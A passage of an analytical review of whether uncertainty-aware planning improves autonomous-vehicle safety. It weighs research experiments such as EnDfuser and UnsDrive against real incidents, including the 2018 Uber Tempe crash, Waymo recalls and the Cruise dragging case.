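| 1 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 3.2 s | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 1.8 s | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.8 s | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 2.4 s | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 2.0 s | 0.47 |

Larger margins from more stated uncertainty did not make the car safer. In the table, HAICU's time to collision was longest with the original covariances and shorter at every larger setting, while progress hardly changed. Very large uncertainty regions may block every comfortable path and leave the planner with only awkward ones, though the experiment does not test this.

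Shrinking the covariance to a third of its original size gave the best score, raising it from 0.73 to 0.77, but the difference is less than one standard error. The unscaled covariance scored 0.79 in the main 8 s comparison. Trajectron++ scored 0.56 and 0.55 in the two tests, which suggests that they used the same horizon. If they did, repeating the experiment without scaling changed the score by more than the best scaling did. The lower scores at three to five times the original covariance are more convincing, because all three settings agree.

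The Trajectron++ results show that margin size is only part of the explanation. With its covariance cut to a quarter, the model's typical spread at 8 s would be about 1.2 m, close to HAICU's, but it still scored only 0.58. Shah and colleagues point to manoeuvres it failed to predict, such as a right turn by a vehicle behind, which put the regions in the wrong places. But constant-velocity forecasts miss every turn and still scored much better. Trajectron++ also produced by far the jerkiest driving at 8 s, so its forecasts may have changed too much from one update to the next.

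A full-size off-road vehicle drove more slowly when its planner allowed for more uncertainty. The planner in *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* requires the vehicle's possible positions over the next 5 s to stay clear of obstacles and unseen ground. The researchers ran the vehicle on the same trails twice and doubled the scale of the predicted noise in one run. With the doubled noise, the average speed was 9.5 m/s instead of 10.75 m/s on a 1.9 km section, and 10.3 m/s instead of 11 m/s on a section of about 1 km.

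The vehicle was therefore more cautious, but the experiment can't establish whether it was safer, because it included only one run at each setting and didn't compare accidents or near misses. An earlier version of the software, which used hand-written speed limits instead, had rolled the vehicle into a ditch at a narrow gap that the new version passed slowly. That is encouraging, but the two versions may differ in other ways.

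### Braking when candidate plans disagree

*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) describes EnDfuser, a driving system that can brake when its uncertainty is high. EnDfuser uses the perception network of an existing system, TransFuser++. A diffusion model then produces 128 candidate paths for the next 2 s, and the car follows one chosen at random. The system measures uncertainty as the variance of the speeds that the paths imply. Under an optional rule, the car brakes if this variance exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.4 m²/s², an even split between stopping and driving at 1.3 m/s would make the car brake.

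EnDfuser was tested in the CARLA simulator on Longest6 and on LAV, a set of shorter routes in towns not used in training. Each result is the average of 27 evaluations, nine for each of three trained networks.

| Routes and braking threshold | Driving score | Vehicle collisions per km | Timeout rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAV, no rule | 76.4 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| LAV, 0.4 | 78.1 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| LAV, 0.3 | 77.1 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
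| Longest6, no rule | 62.6 | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Longest6, 0.4 | 61.9 | 1.02 | 0.20 |
| Longest6, 0.3 | 61.6 | 1.11 | 0.17 |

The rule's best result was a gain of 1.7 points on LAV, which is about 1.4 standard errors even if all 27 evaluations are independent. A threshold of 0.3 makes the car brake more often, but it reduced collisions less on LAV and not at all on Longest6.

Unlike most researchers, Wintel and colleagues checked whether slower driving alone could explain the gain. With LAV, the car averaged about 8 km/h, and they lowered its speed by 0.5 or 1 km/h regardless of uncertainty. The larger reduction raised the driving score about as much as the rule did but caused more timeouts. They conclude that the rule is more likely to brake the car in dangerous situations. This is plausible, but the driving score alone doesn't distinguish the rule's effect from that of driving slightly slower.

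One of their figures casts further doubt on the rule's effect. They report that the variance exceeded 0.4 in fewer than 0.001% of about 700,000 frames in a Longest6 evaluation, or fewer than seven frames. Over roughly 50 km of driving, the car had about four fewer collisions when it used the rule. So little braking could hardly explain that difference. Either the percentage is a misprint or most of the difference is due to chance.

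Wintel and colleagues also examined the 100 highest spikes in uncertainty during one Longest6 evaluation. The car was interacting with other road users in 83 of them, including 36 during lane changes or junction crossings. The other 17 had no visible cause. Seven of the 100 scenes involved a collision, and nine more involved unsafe behaviour, such as cutting across traffic or stopping for no reason. The average collision rate implies more than 50 vehicle collisions in the evaluation, so perhaps one in eight coincided with one of these spikes.

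Wintel and colleagues note that at the unexplained spikes, the car either slowed down or set off from a standstill. The car slows because some of the candidate paths are slow. Although this looks like caution, nothing in EnDfuser's controls uses the variance without the braking rule. If half of the paths imply stopping and half imply 2 m/s, the variance is 1 m²/s² and the average speed is 1 m/s. Because the system keeps picking a new path at random, the car will tend to slow down.

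A busy junction can therefore cause both the slowing and the disagreement. In the runs without the rule, uncertainty accompanied the slowing but did not cause it. Only comparing runs with and without the rule tests whether acting on uncertainty helps, and the results are too noisy to tell.

### Removing one source of uncertainty at a time

Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, built a planner that gives way when uncertainty makes a collision too likely. It estimates whether another vehicle will turn left, turn right or go straight, and forecasts a path for each. It then computes the probability of a collision, allowing for errors in the forecast and in both vehicles' positions. If that probability exceeds 1% for the most likely option, the car must stay in its lane, short of the other vehicle's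 path.

Each version drove 100 simulated crossings of a four-way junction with one other vehicle. The times are averages for runs in which the car reached the far side.

| Version | Collisions | Successful crossings | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0 | 100 | 11.9 s |
| Random guess at the other driver's intention | 29 | 71 | 11.3 s |
| Straight-line forecasts | 9 | 80 | 11.9 s |
| Near-perfect position measurements | 5 | 95 | 11.7 s |
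| Same forecasts, ordinary chance constraints | 10 | 58 | 11.9 s |
| Best-estimate planner, straight-line forecasts | 36 | 64 | 7.7 s |

The full system was much slower than the best-estimate planner and had no collisions in 100 runs, although that result is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. The other results suggest that accurate predictions, rather than caution, explain its safety. The best-estimate planner expected every vehicle to go straight, and it collided in 35 of the 37 runs in which the other vehicle turned left. With random guesses about intention, the car's successful crossings took almost as long as the full system's, but it still had 29 collisions because it gave way to the wrong path.

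The random guesses are also a poor test of uncertainty. Xu and colleagues gave the planner a single random intention as if it were certain, and that intention was wrong two thirds of the time. This shows that false information is dangerous. A test of removing only the uncertainty would give the planner the most likely intention without its probability.

The version with near-perfect measurements comes closer to a test of caution. Smaller position errors led the system to compute lower collision probabilities, and the car drove more assertively. When the other vehicle went straight, the average closest gap in successful runs shrank from 18 cm to 12 cm, and all five collisions happened in these runs. The difference between five collisions and none is just short of conventional statistical significance. The margin for position errors had apparently also covered something else, such as the distance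 the car needs to brake.

How the planner responds to uncertainty matters as much as the estimate. The version with ordinary chance constraints used the same forecasts as the full system, but the margins it required were sometimes wider than the lane. When that happened, the planner found no solution and repeated its last workable command. The car had 10 collisions and failed to get across in another 32 runs.

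The full system's caution also slowed the car when the other vehicle turned right and the two paths did not cross. The car took 9.2 s, compared with 7.4 s with the best-estimate planner.

Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two small robots in a 3 m square. In one run, the other robot zigzagged, which matched none of the three intentions in the model. The estimated intention kept switching, so the computed risk stayed high and the robot under test waited. It crossed safely in 15.3 s, longer than in any of the three ordinary runs. This is a good example of uncertainty making a robot cautious when another robot's behaviour falls outside the model's assumptions, but it is only one run. The experiment also did not test perception, because a motion-capture system supplied the positions.

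### Hidden ground and unknown objects

Zeng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *UnsDrive*, consider ground that the sensors have not observed. Their planner is for vehicles in open-pit mines, where slopes and heaps of material hide much of the terrain. It divides the space around the vehicle into small cells and calculates V, the share of recent frames in which the lidar observed each cell. If p is the network's original probability that a cell contains an obstacle, the risk for a single cell is

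risk = V × p + α × (1 − V)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for unobserved space. Suppose α is 0.5 and the lidar observed a cell in one frame out of five. If the cell looks empty (p = 0), its risk is 0.4 instead of 0. If it seems to contain a rock (p = 0.9), its risk is 0.18 + 0.4 = 0.58, lower than the 0.9 for a rock in full view. The formula makes the planner more careful about hidden ground that looks clear, but less careful about a half-hidden rock.

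The researchers added the system's parts one by one and tested each version in open loop and in a closed-loop mine simulator. The last two columns are open-loop results.

| Version | Driving score | Success rate | Distance from expert's path | Plans that collide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner | 76.1 | 55.1% | 0.96 m | 0.39% |
| With occupied, free and unobserved cells | 79.4 | 63.9% | 0.71 m | 0.26% |
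| With a training penalty for risky cells | 82.5 | 65.6% | 0.58 m | 0.14% |
| With risk in the choice of path | 84.3 | 68.6% | 0.44 m | 0.10% |

Giving the planner the cells as an input raised the success rate the most, by almost nine percentage points. Zeng and colleagues did not test cells without the unobserved category, so much of this gain could come from a better description of the terrain. The last step, which changes how the planner chooses among the same candidate paths, added 1.7 points to the driving score and 3 percentage points to the success rate.

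In open-loop tests, the plans came closer to the expert's path as collisions fell, which suggests that the planner became more accurate. Zeng and colleagues report no speeds, gaps, closed-loop collision counts or error bars, so it is unclear whether the vehicle drove more cautiously.

In the slower CARLA tests by Chen and colleagues, resolving uncertainty about unknown objects worked better than driving cautiously around them. With the onboard software alone, caution raised the average time on successful runs from 42.5 s with no unknown objects to 55.4 s with two, and the success rate was the lowest of the three systems tested. With SIGMA, which resolved the uncertainty, the time rose only from 43.0 s to 45.4 s, and the car completed nearly all its runs.

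### What explains the gains

Better information explains more of these results than caution does. Xu and colleagues' car needed information about which way the other vehicle would turn, and much of UnsDrive's improvement came from a more complete representation of the terrain. Shah and colleagues' results are an exception, because HAICU's forecasts were less accurate but led to better driving. Caution is a less likely explanation there too, since HAICU's margins were smaller than those from Trajectron++.

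The next most likely explanation is that the car chooses better among its plans. This fits the last step of the UnsDrive test and RIP's higher success rates on unfamiliar roads. It may also fit Mimir, whose collision results improved when it modelled the uncertainty of its goal point. Xing and colleagues hypothesise that this helped the system capture risky interactions with nearby road users. Marvi and colleagues used uncertainty only in training, so their finished network cannot respond to it on the road.

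The evidence for caution is clearest where engineers tied speed or right of way directly to uncertainty, as in the off-road vehicle and Xu and colleagues' junction planner. *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (2026) suggests that such caution does not always slow the journey. When simulated cars used predictions of other drivers' intentions without accounting for the uncertainty in those predictions, they drove faster, but fewer reached their destinations. Accounting for the uncertainty reduced collisions and kept most of the gain in speed.

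A more decisive experiment would compare two cars with the same forecasts, the same planner and the same amount of braking. One would brake when its uncertainty was high, and the other at times unrelated to its uncertainty. If the first car had fewer collisions, that would show that the uncertainty estimate helps it choose when to be careful. Wintel and colleagues' uniform slowdown comes close to this comparison, but a clear answer would require training many more networks.

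## What happened on public roads

Investigators can often reconstruct from a car's logs what its software detected and when, and how the car responded. These records seldom include probabilities, so they may show that a car failed to slow down without showing whether its software had computed any uncertainty. Nor can investigators rerun a real crash with the uncertainty estimate switched off to see whether the car would have behaved differently.

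Two US agencies supply most of the evidence. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and makes recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and receives manufacturers' recall reports. For a self-driving car, a recall usually means a software update or a limit on where the car may drive.

### A trailer across the highway

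On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling east near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot controlling its speed and steering. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, an oncoming lorry turned left across the highway and the car hit its trailer, killing the car's driver.

The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a lorry crossing the car's path and that the system could not do so, New Equipment Digest reports. It therefore did not slow the car. The usual explanation, that the perception system mistook the trailer's white side for bright sky, suggests that it compared two possibilities and picked the wrong one. Nothing in the NTSB's finding suggests that the software registered uncertainty and then discarded it.

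Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said the car lacked safeguards to stop drivers from using the system on certain roads. A map can show whether a road has crossing traffic, so such a safeguard doesn't need an uncertainty estimate.

### The changing labels in Tempe

The 2018 Uber crash is a better example of lost information. On the night of 18 March, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car had been travelling at about 20 m/s (45 mph). The NTSB used the car's logs to reconstruct how the software had labelled her.

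| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
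| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking across the road throughout, but each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It relied instead on a typical goal for the new label, such as following the lane. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary.

The label "pedestrian" never appeared in the timeline, and even if it had, the software might not have predicted a crossing. The software gave pedestrians an explicit goal only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from their speed, but only if it kept detecting them as pedestrians.

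For much of this time, the car had room to stop. At 3.9 s before impact, it was 74 m away, and gentle braking at 3 m/s² would have stopped it in about 67 m. At 1.5 s, the software planned to steer around the object, but at 1.2 s that plan no longer worked and the car had roughly 22 m left. It needed about 27 m to stop even at 7 m/s², the hardest braking Uber allowed the software to use.

Uber had also programmed the software to hold off braking in an emergency for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it was concerned that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

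When it ended, 0.2 s before impact, the software could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at about 17 m/s.

The car would have hit her even without the delay. Braking at the full 7 m/s² from the start of the delay would have cut the impact speed to roughly 8 m/s. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and under that limit the impact speed would still have been about 15 m/s. The car's best chance to avoid her came in the few seconds before the delay, when gentle braking would have been enough.

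The NTSB's timeline lists labels and predicted paths but no probabilities, so it does not show whether the software measured how unstable its labels were. Either way, the car had started to slow slightly only for a planned right turn, not for the object it was tracking. HAICU, the predictor that receives class probabilities, avoids this particular problem because it uses an object's past motion even when its label changes.

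The human backup failed too. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last 6 seconds. The NTSB also criticised Uber's oversight of its operators and its decision to remove the second person from each test car.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, and to brake as hard as permitted even when braking could not prevent a crash. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have identified the woman correctly and begun controlled braking more than 4 s before the impact. This is Uber's own assessment, but it is consistent with the distances in the logs.

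### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's investigation EA26002 concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which requires a driver to supervise it. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on reporting by Electrek. It also covers nine crashes, one fatal and one causing an injury, in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust had impaired the cameras. The investigation is at the engineering analysis stage, the last before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall.

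The software has an alert for degraded operation, so it must detect some problems. In 2024, Tesla changed this alert from red to yellow and removed its sound, and NHTSA is examining that change. The news report does not cover how the software detects a degraded camera or whether the alert appeared before any of the nine crashes.

The fix depends on whether the software detected the glare. If it didn't, a louder alert would not have helped. If it detected the glare several seconds before a crash but the driver missed a silent yellow message, the alert would be the problem. Detection can be difficult, as Heidrich and colleagues found with a single corrupted camera.

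NHTSA has also asked for material related to an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us". The agency believes the document may show what Tesla knew about the weaknesses of relying on cameras alone. Tesla announced in May 2021 that it was removing the front radar from the Model 3 and Model Y. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, later acknowledged privately that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no satisfactory radar was available.

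If a vehicle leaves no trace in foggy images, training on more of them cannot help the car detect it, but radar might. The investigation has not established that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

### Slowing for water without stopping

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody on board came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross but continued at reduced speed. The water was impassable. Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads, where the car could lose control.

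Here the car responded too weakly to a doubtful detection. The filing gives no probability, depth or speed, so it does not show whether the car underestimated the danger or assessed it correctly and chose the wrong action.

Slowing down can give a car a better view of a cyclist, but floodwater hides the road, so the car's sensors may reveal little about the depth until it drives in. Without another source of information, the car would have to stop or turn back before entering the water.

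The same day, Waymo restricted driving when and where fast roads were more likely to flood, using weather-related controls and map changes. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and on 6 May Waymo was still working on a permanent solution. The restrictions reduce the number of floods the cars encounter, but they don't improve how a car responds to one.

### Closed freeway lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in April in which Waymo's cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs in Phoenix and drove past them into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it made some operational changes. On 18 May, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

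Waymo gave two explanations for the May events, and both may apply. Some cars may not have recognised the construction zone. The software also gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, a manoeuvre meant to be cautious would have taken the car somewhere more dangerous, and a stronger aversion to the hazard it was avoiding would have made the problem worse.

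Waymo's June update improved recognition of construction zones and changed the software's priorities. It also makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in one, a rare public example of a company tying speed directly to an uncertain detection. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that enter these zones, and began resuming freeway operations on 25 June.

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, safety researcher Koopman described the construction-zone events as part of a pattern of inadequate quick repairs. The autumn events support that criticism. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often, but a few days later three cars entered freeway lanes closed off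 with cones.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, the DMV pointed to three cars that entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. It is unclear whether these are the three that Wilkins dates to after the update. The DMV also pointed to a car that tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes the DMV's complaint of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones".

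Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide and filed a recall, NHTSA number 26E086, on 19 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covers all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles. Waymo said the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries and that it was still developing the remedy, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026).

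None of these accounts describes how sure the software was that the lanes were open. Some cars may have missed the cones, while others may have detected them but given them too little weight. The first problem requires better perception, and the second requires a planner that gives cones more weight.

### Cars that moved off too soon

In two other recalls, Waymo's cars were cautious at first but did not stay that way. The second recall of 19 November followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal reports that the car followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. According to Rivers, the fault was that the cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had completed the software update on 6 November.

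An earlier recall concerned school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars would stop, or begin to stop, for a bus with its red lights flashing and then proceed before the lights were off or the stop arm was back in. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's software update had worked. Most of the violations under review happened after the company said it had deployed the update.

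In these cases, the rule for returning to normal driving matters as much as the rule for stopping. If an officer signals a car to stop and a lorry then blocks the view, the instruction still applies. A system that stores the instruction can wait for evidence that it has changed. One that relies on the latest image may drive on because it no longer detects the officer. The public accounts do not show which of these Waymo's software did.

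### Pulling over after a collision

A car can also cause harm by carrying out a standard safety manoeuvre, such as pulling over, at the wrong time. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 m.

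In its recall filing the following month, Cruise explained that the software had detected the collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. After a side impact, the car was supposed to move out of traffic, which is usually a reasonable way to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software to keep them stationary after more types of collision.

That explanation doesn't show that the software was uncertain about the type of impact. The software misclassified the impact, and the pull-over appears to have been the normal response to an impact of the type it identified, so a trigger based on the software's confidence might not have prevented the pull-over.

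Staying still by default after a collision could have prevented the dragging without any estimate of uncertainty. A stopped car blocks a lane and may be hit from behind, but moving before it has located a pedestrian may kill someone. On a city street, the risk of killing someone is usually serious enough that the car should stay still until its sensors or a remote operator can rule it out.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that October, both for deployment and for testing without a person on board, according to a California State Assembly document.

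### When a whole fleet has the same question

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 homes and businesses and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars stalled at junctions and in traffic lanes, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo said it had designed the cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but that they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited. Waymo did not publish the number of requests, the waiting times or the level of uncertainty that triggered a request.

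Asking an operator for confirmation is sensible for a single car at a broken traffic light, but the approach fails when the same event prompts hundreds of cars to ask. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and each needs an operator 0.5% of the time, so on average five cars need one at any moment. If the cars' needs are independent, 12 operators are enough about 99.8% of the time.

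Let N be the number of cars, p the share of time that each needs help, and ρ the correlation between any two cars' needs. The variance in the number of cars needing help at once is

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

The standard deviation is 2.2 cars when ρ = 0 and about 16 when ρ = 0.05. In both cases the average is five cars and each car needs help 0.5% of the time, so a company that monitors only the average rate cannot detect the difference.

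When requests for help are independent, a fleet four times as large has only twice the standard deviation in the number of requests, so it needs fewer spare operators per car. If they are correlated, however, the standard deviation grows almost in proportion to the fleet. A company that uses fewer operators per car as it grows may therefore become less able to handle a power cut.

Requests also keep coming while the traffic lights are off. Suppose 500 cars are in the affected area and each reaches a dark junction every two minutes, making 250 arrivals a minute. If one arrival in ten leads to a request, operators receive 25 requests a minute. Twelve operators who spend 30 seconds on each request can answer 24 a minute. If one arrival in five leads to a request, the backlog initially grows by 26 cars a minute. The growth slows only because waiting cars send no new requests, and by then those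 cars may be blocking the junctions.

Hiring more operators would help, but the company can also answer the same question for many cars at once. If it confirms that a district has lost power, it can tell every car there to treat dark lights as four-way stops. Waymo said after the outage that it was giving its cars this kind of information so that they could proceed more decisively. However, a wrong instruction could cause the whole fleet to make the same mistake at once. Cars running identical software can repeat a mistake even without a central instruction, as the seven cars that entered closed lanes on 18 May did.

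California has since tightened its rules so that emergency officials can tell a company to keep its cars out of an area and remove any already there, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* adds that the cars have two minutes to comply and that companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. In another power cut, a car that cannot move until an operator confirms its next action may miss the two-minute deadline, even if the company answers the official's call on time.

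### Braking for no apparent reason

In 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars that slowed unexpectedly. It closed the investigation, which covered 695,000 vehicles, on 2 July 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) gives the regulator's reasons. Tesla had released software updates in early 2022, and reports had fallen from 300 when the investigation opened to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA also found that the cars kept their lane position and that the gap to the vehicles behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision.

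The last reason is plausible for brief braking. If the Tesla loses 3 m/s and the driver behind copies its braking 1.5 s later, the gap shrinks by only 4.5 m.

The decline in reports is weaker evidence. Drivers decide whether to report an incident, and they may stop reporting once the behaviour is familiar or the news coverage has ended. The counts also aren't adjusted for how far the cars drove. Still, a fall from 300 to three is large enough that a real improvement is the most likely explanation.

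The case resembles excessive caution, but Reuters does not report what caused the braking. A car may brake because its software is unsure whether there is an obstacle, or because the software is wrongly confident that there is one. If the software is wrongly confident, a planner that responds to uncertainty would not prevent the braking.

### Comparing crash rates with human drivers

These incidents come from fleets that drive enormous distances, so they do not show how often such cars crash. Waymo's own comparison covers more than 270 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Sataua reports these results against comparable human drivers:

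| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% lower |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93% lower |

These large differences over a long distance are good evidence that Waymo's service has had far fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. They are less informative about deaths. US crashes kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven, so at that rate 270 million miles would bring only about three deaths. Chance strongly affects any comparison of such small numbers.

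Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the figures may not describe the current cars. As a hypothetical example, suppose that over a certain distance human drivers have 100 crashes, an old software version has 10, and a new version has 40. If the old version drove 200 million miles and the new one drove 70 million, their combined rate would be about 18 crashes over that distance. That is 82% below the human benchmark, even though the new version crashes four times as often as the old one.

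The figures also end in June, before the autumn closures. Robotaxis entered closed lanes at least 24 times between April and November, but no injuries were reported, so these events would hardly have changed the figures anyway. A count of injury crashes also leaves out the hours of congestion during a power cut and a fire engine's delay behind a stalled robotaxi, so a fleet can have a low crash rate and still behave in ways a regulator reasonably considers dangerous.

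Even a perfect comparison with human drivers could not show how much the handling of uncertainty affects safety. Waymo's cars also have lidar and radar, cannot be drunk or distracted, and can get help from remote staff, and the company decides where and in what weather they drive. If their injury crash rate is 18% of the human rate, the same cars without any response to uncertainty might have a rate of 19% or 60%, and the published figure would be 18% either way.

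A company could investigate this by changing how a random half of its fleet handles uncertainty, but it would need a very long trial to measure the effect on injuries. Suppose the cars have one injury crash per million miles. For an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of one fifth, the company would need about 350 million miles with the change and 350 million without it. It could get an answer sooner by counting more frequent events, such as hard braking, near misses and entries into closed lanes. It could also replay recorded near misses in simulation with the uncertainty response switched off, although the result would depend on how realistically the simulated road users reacted.
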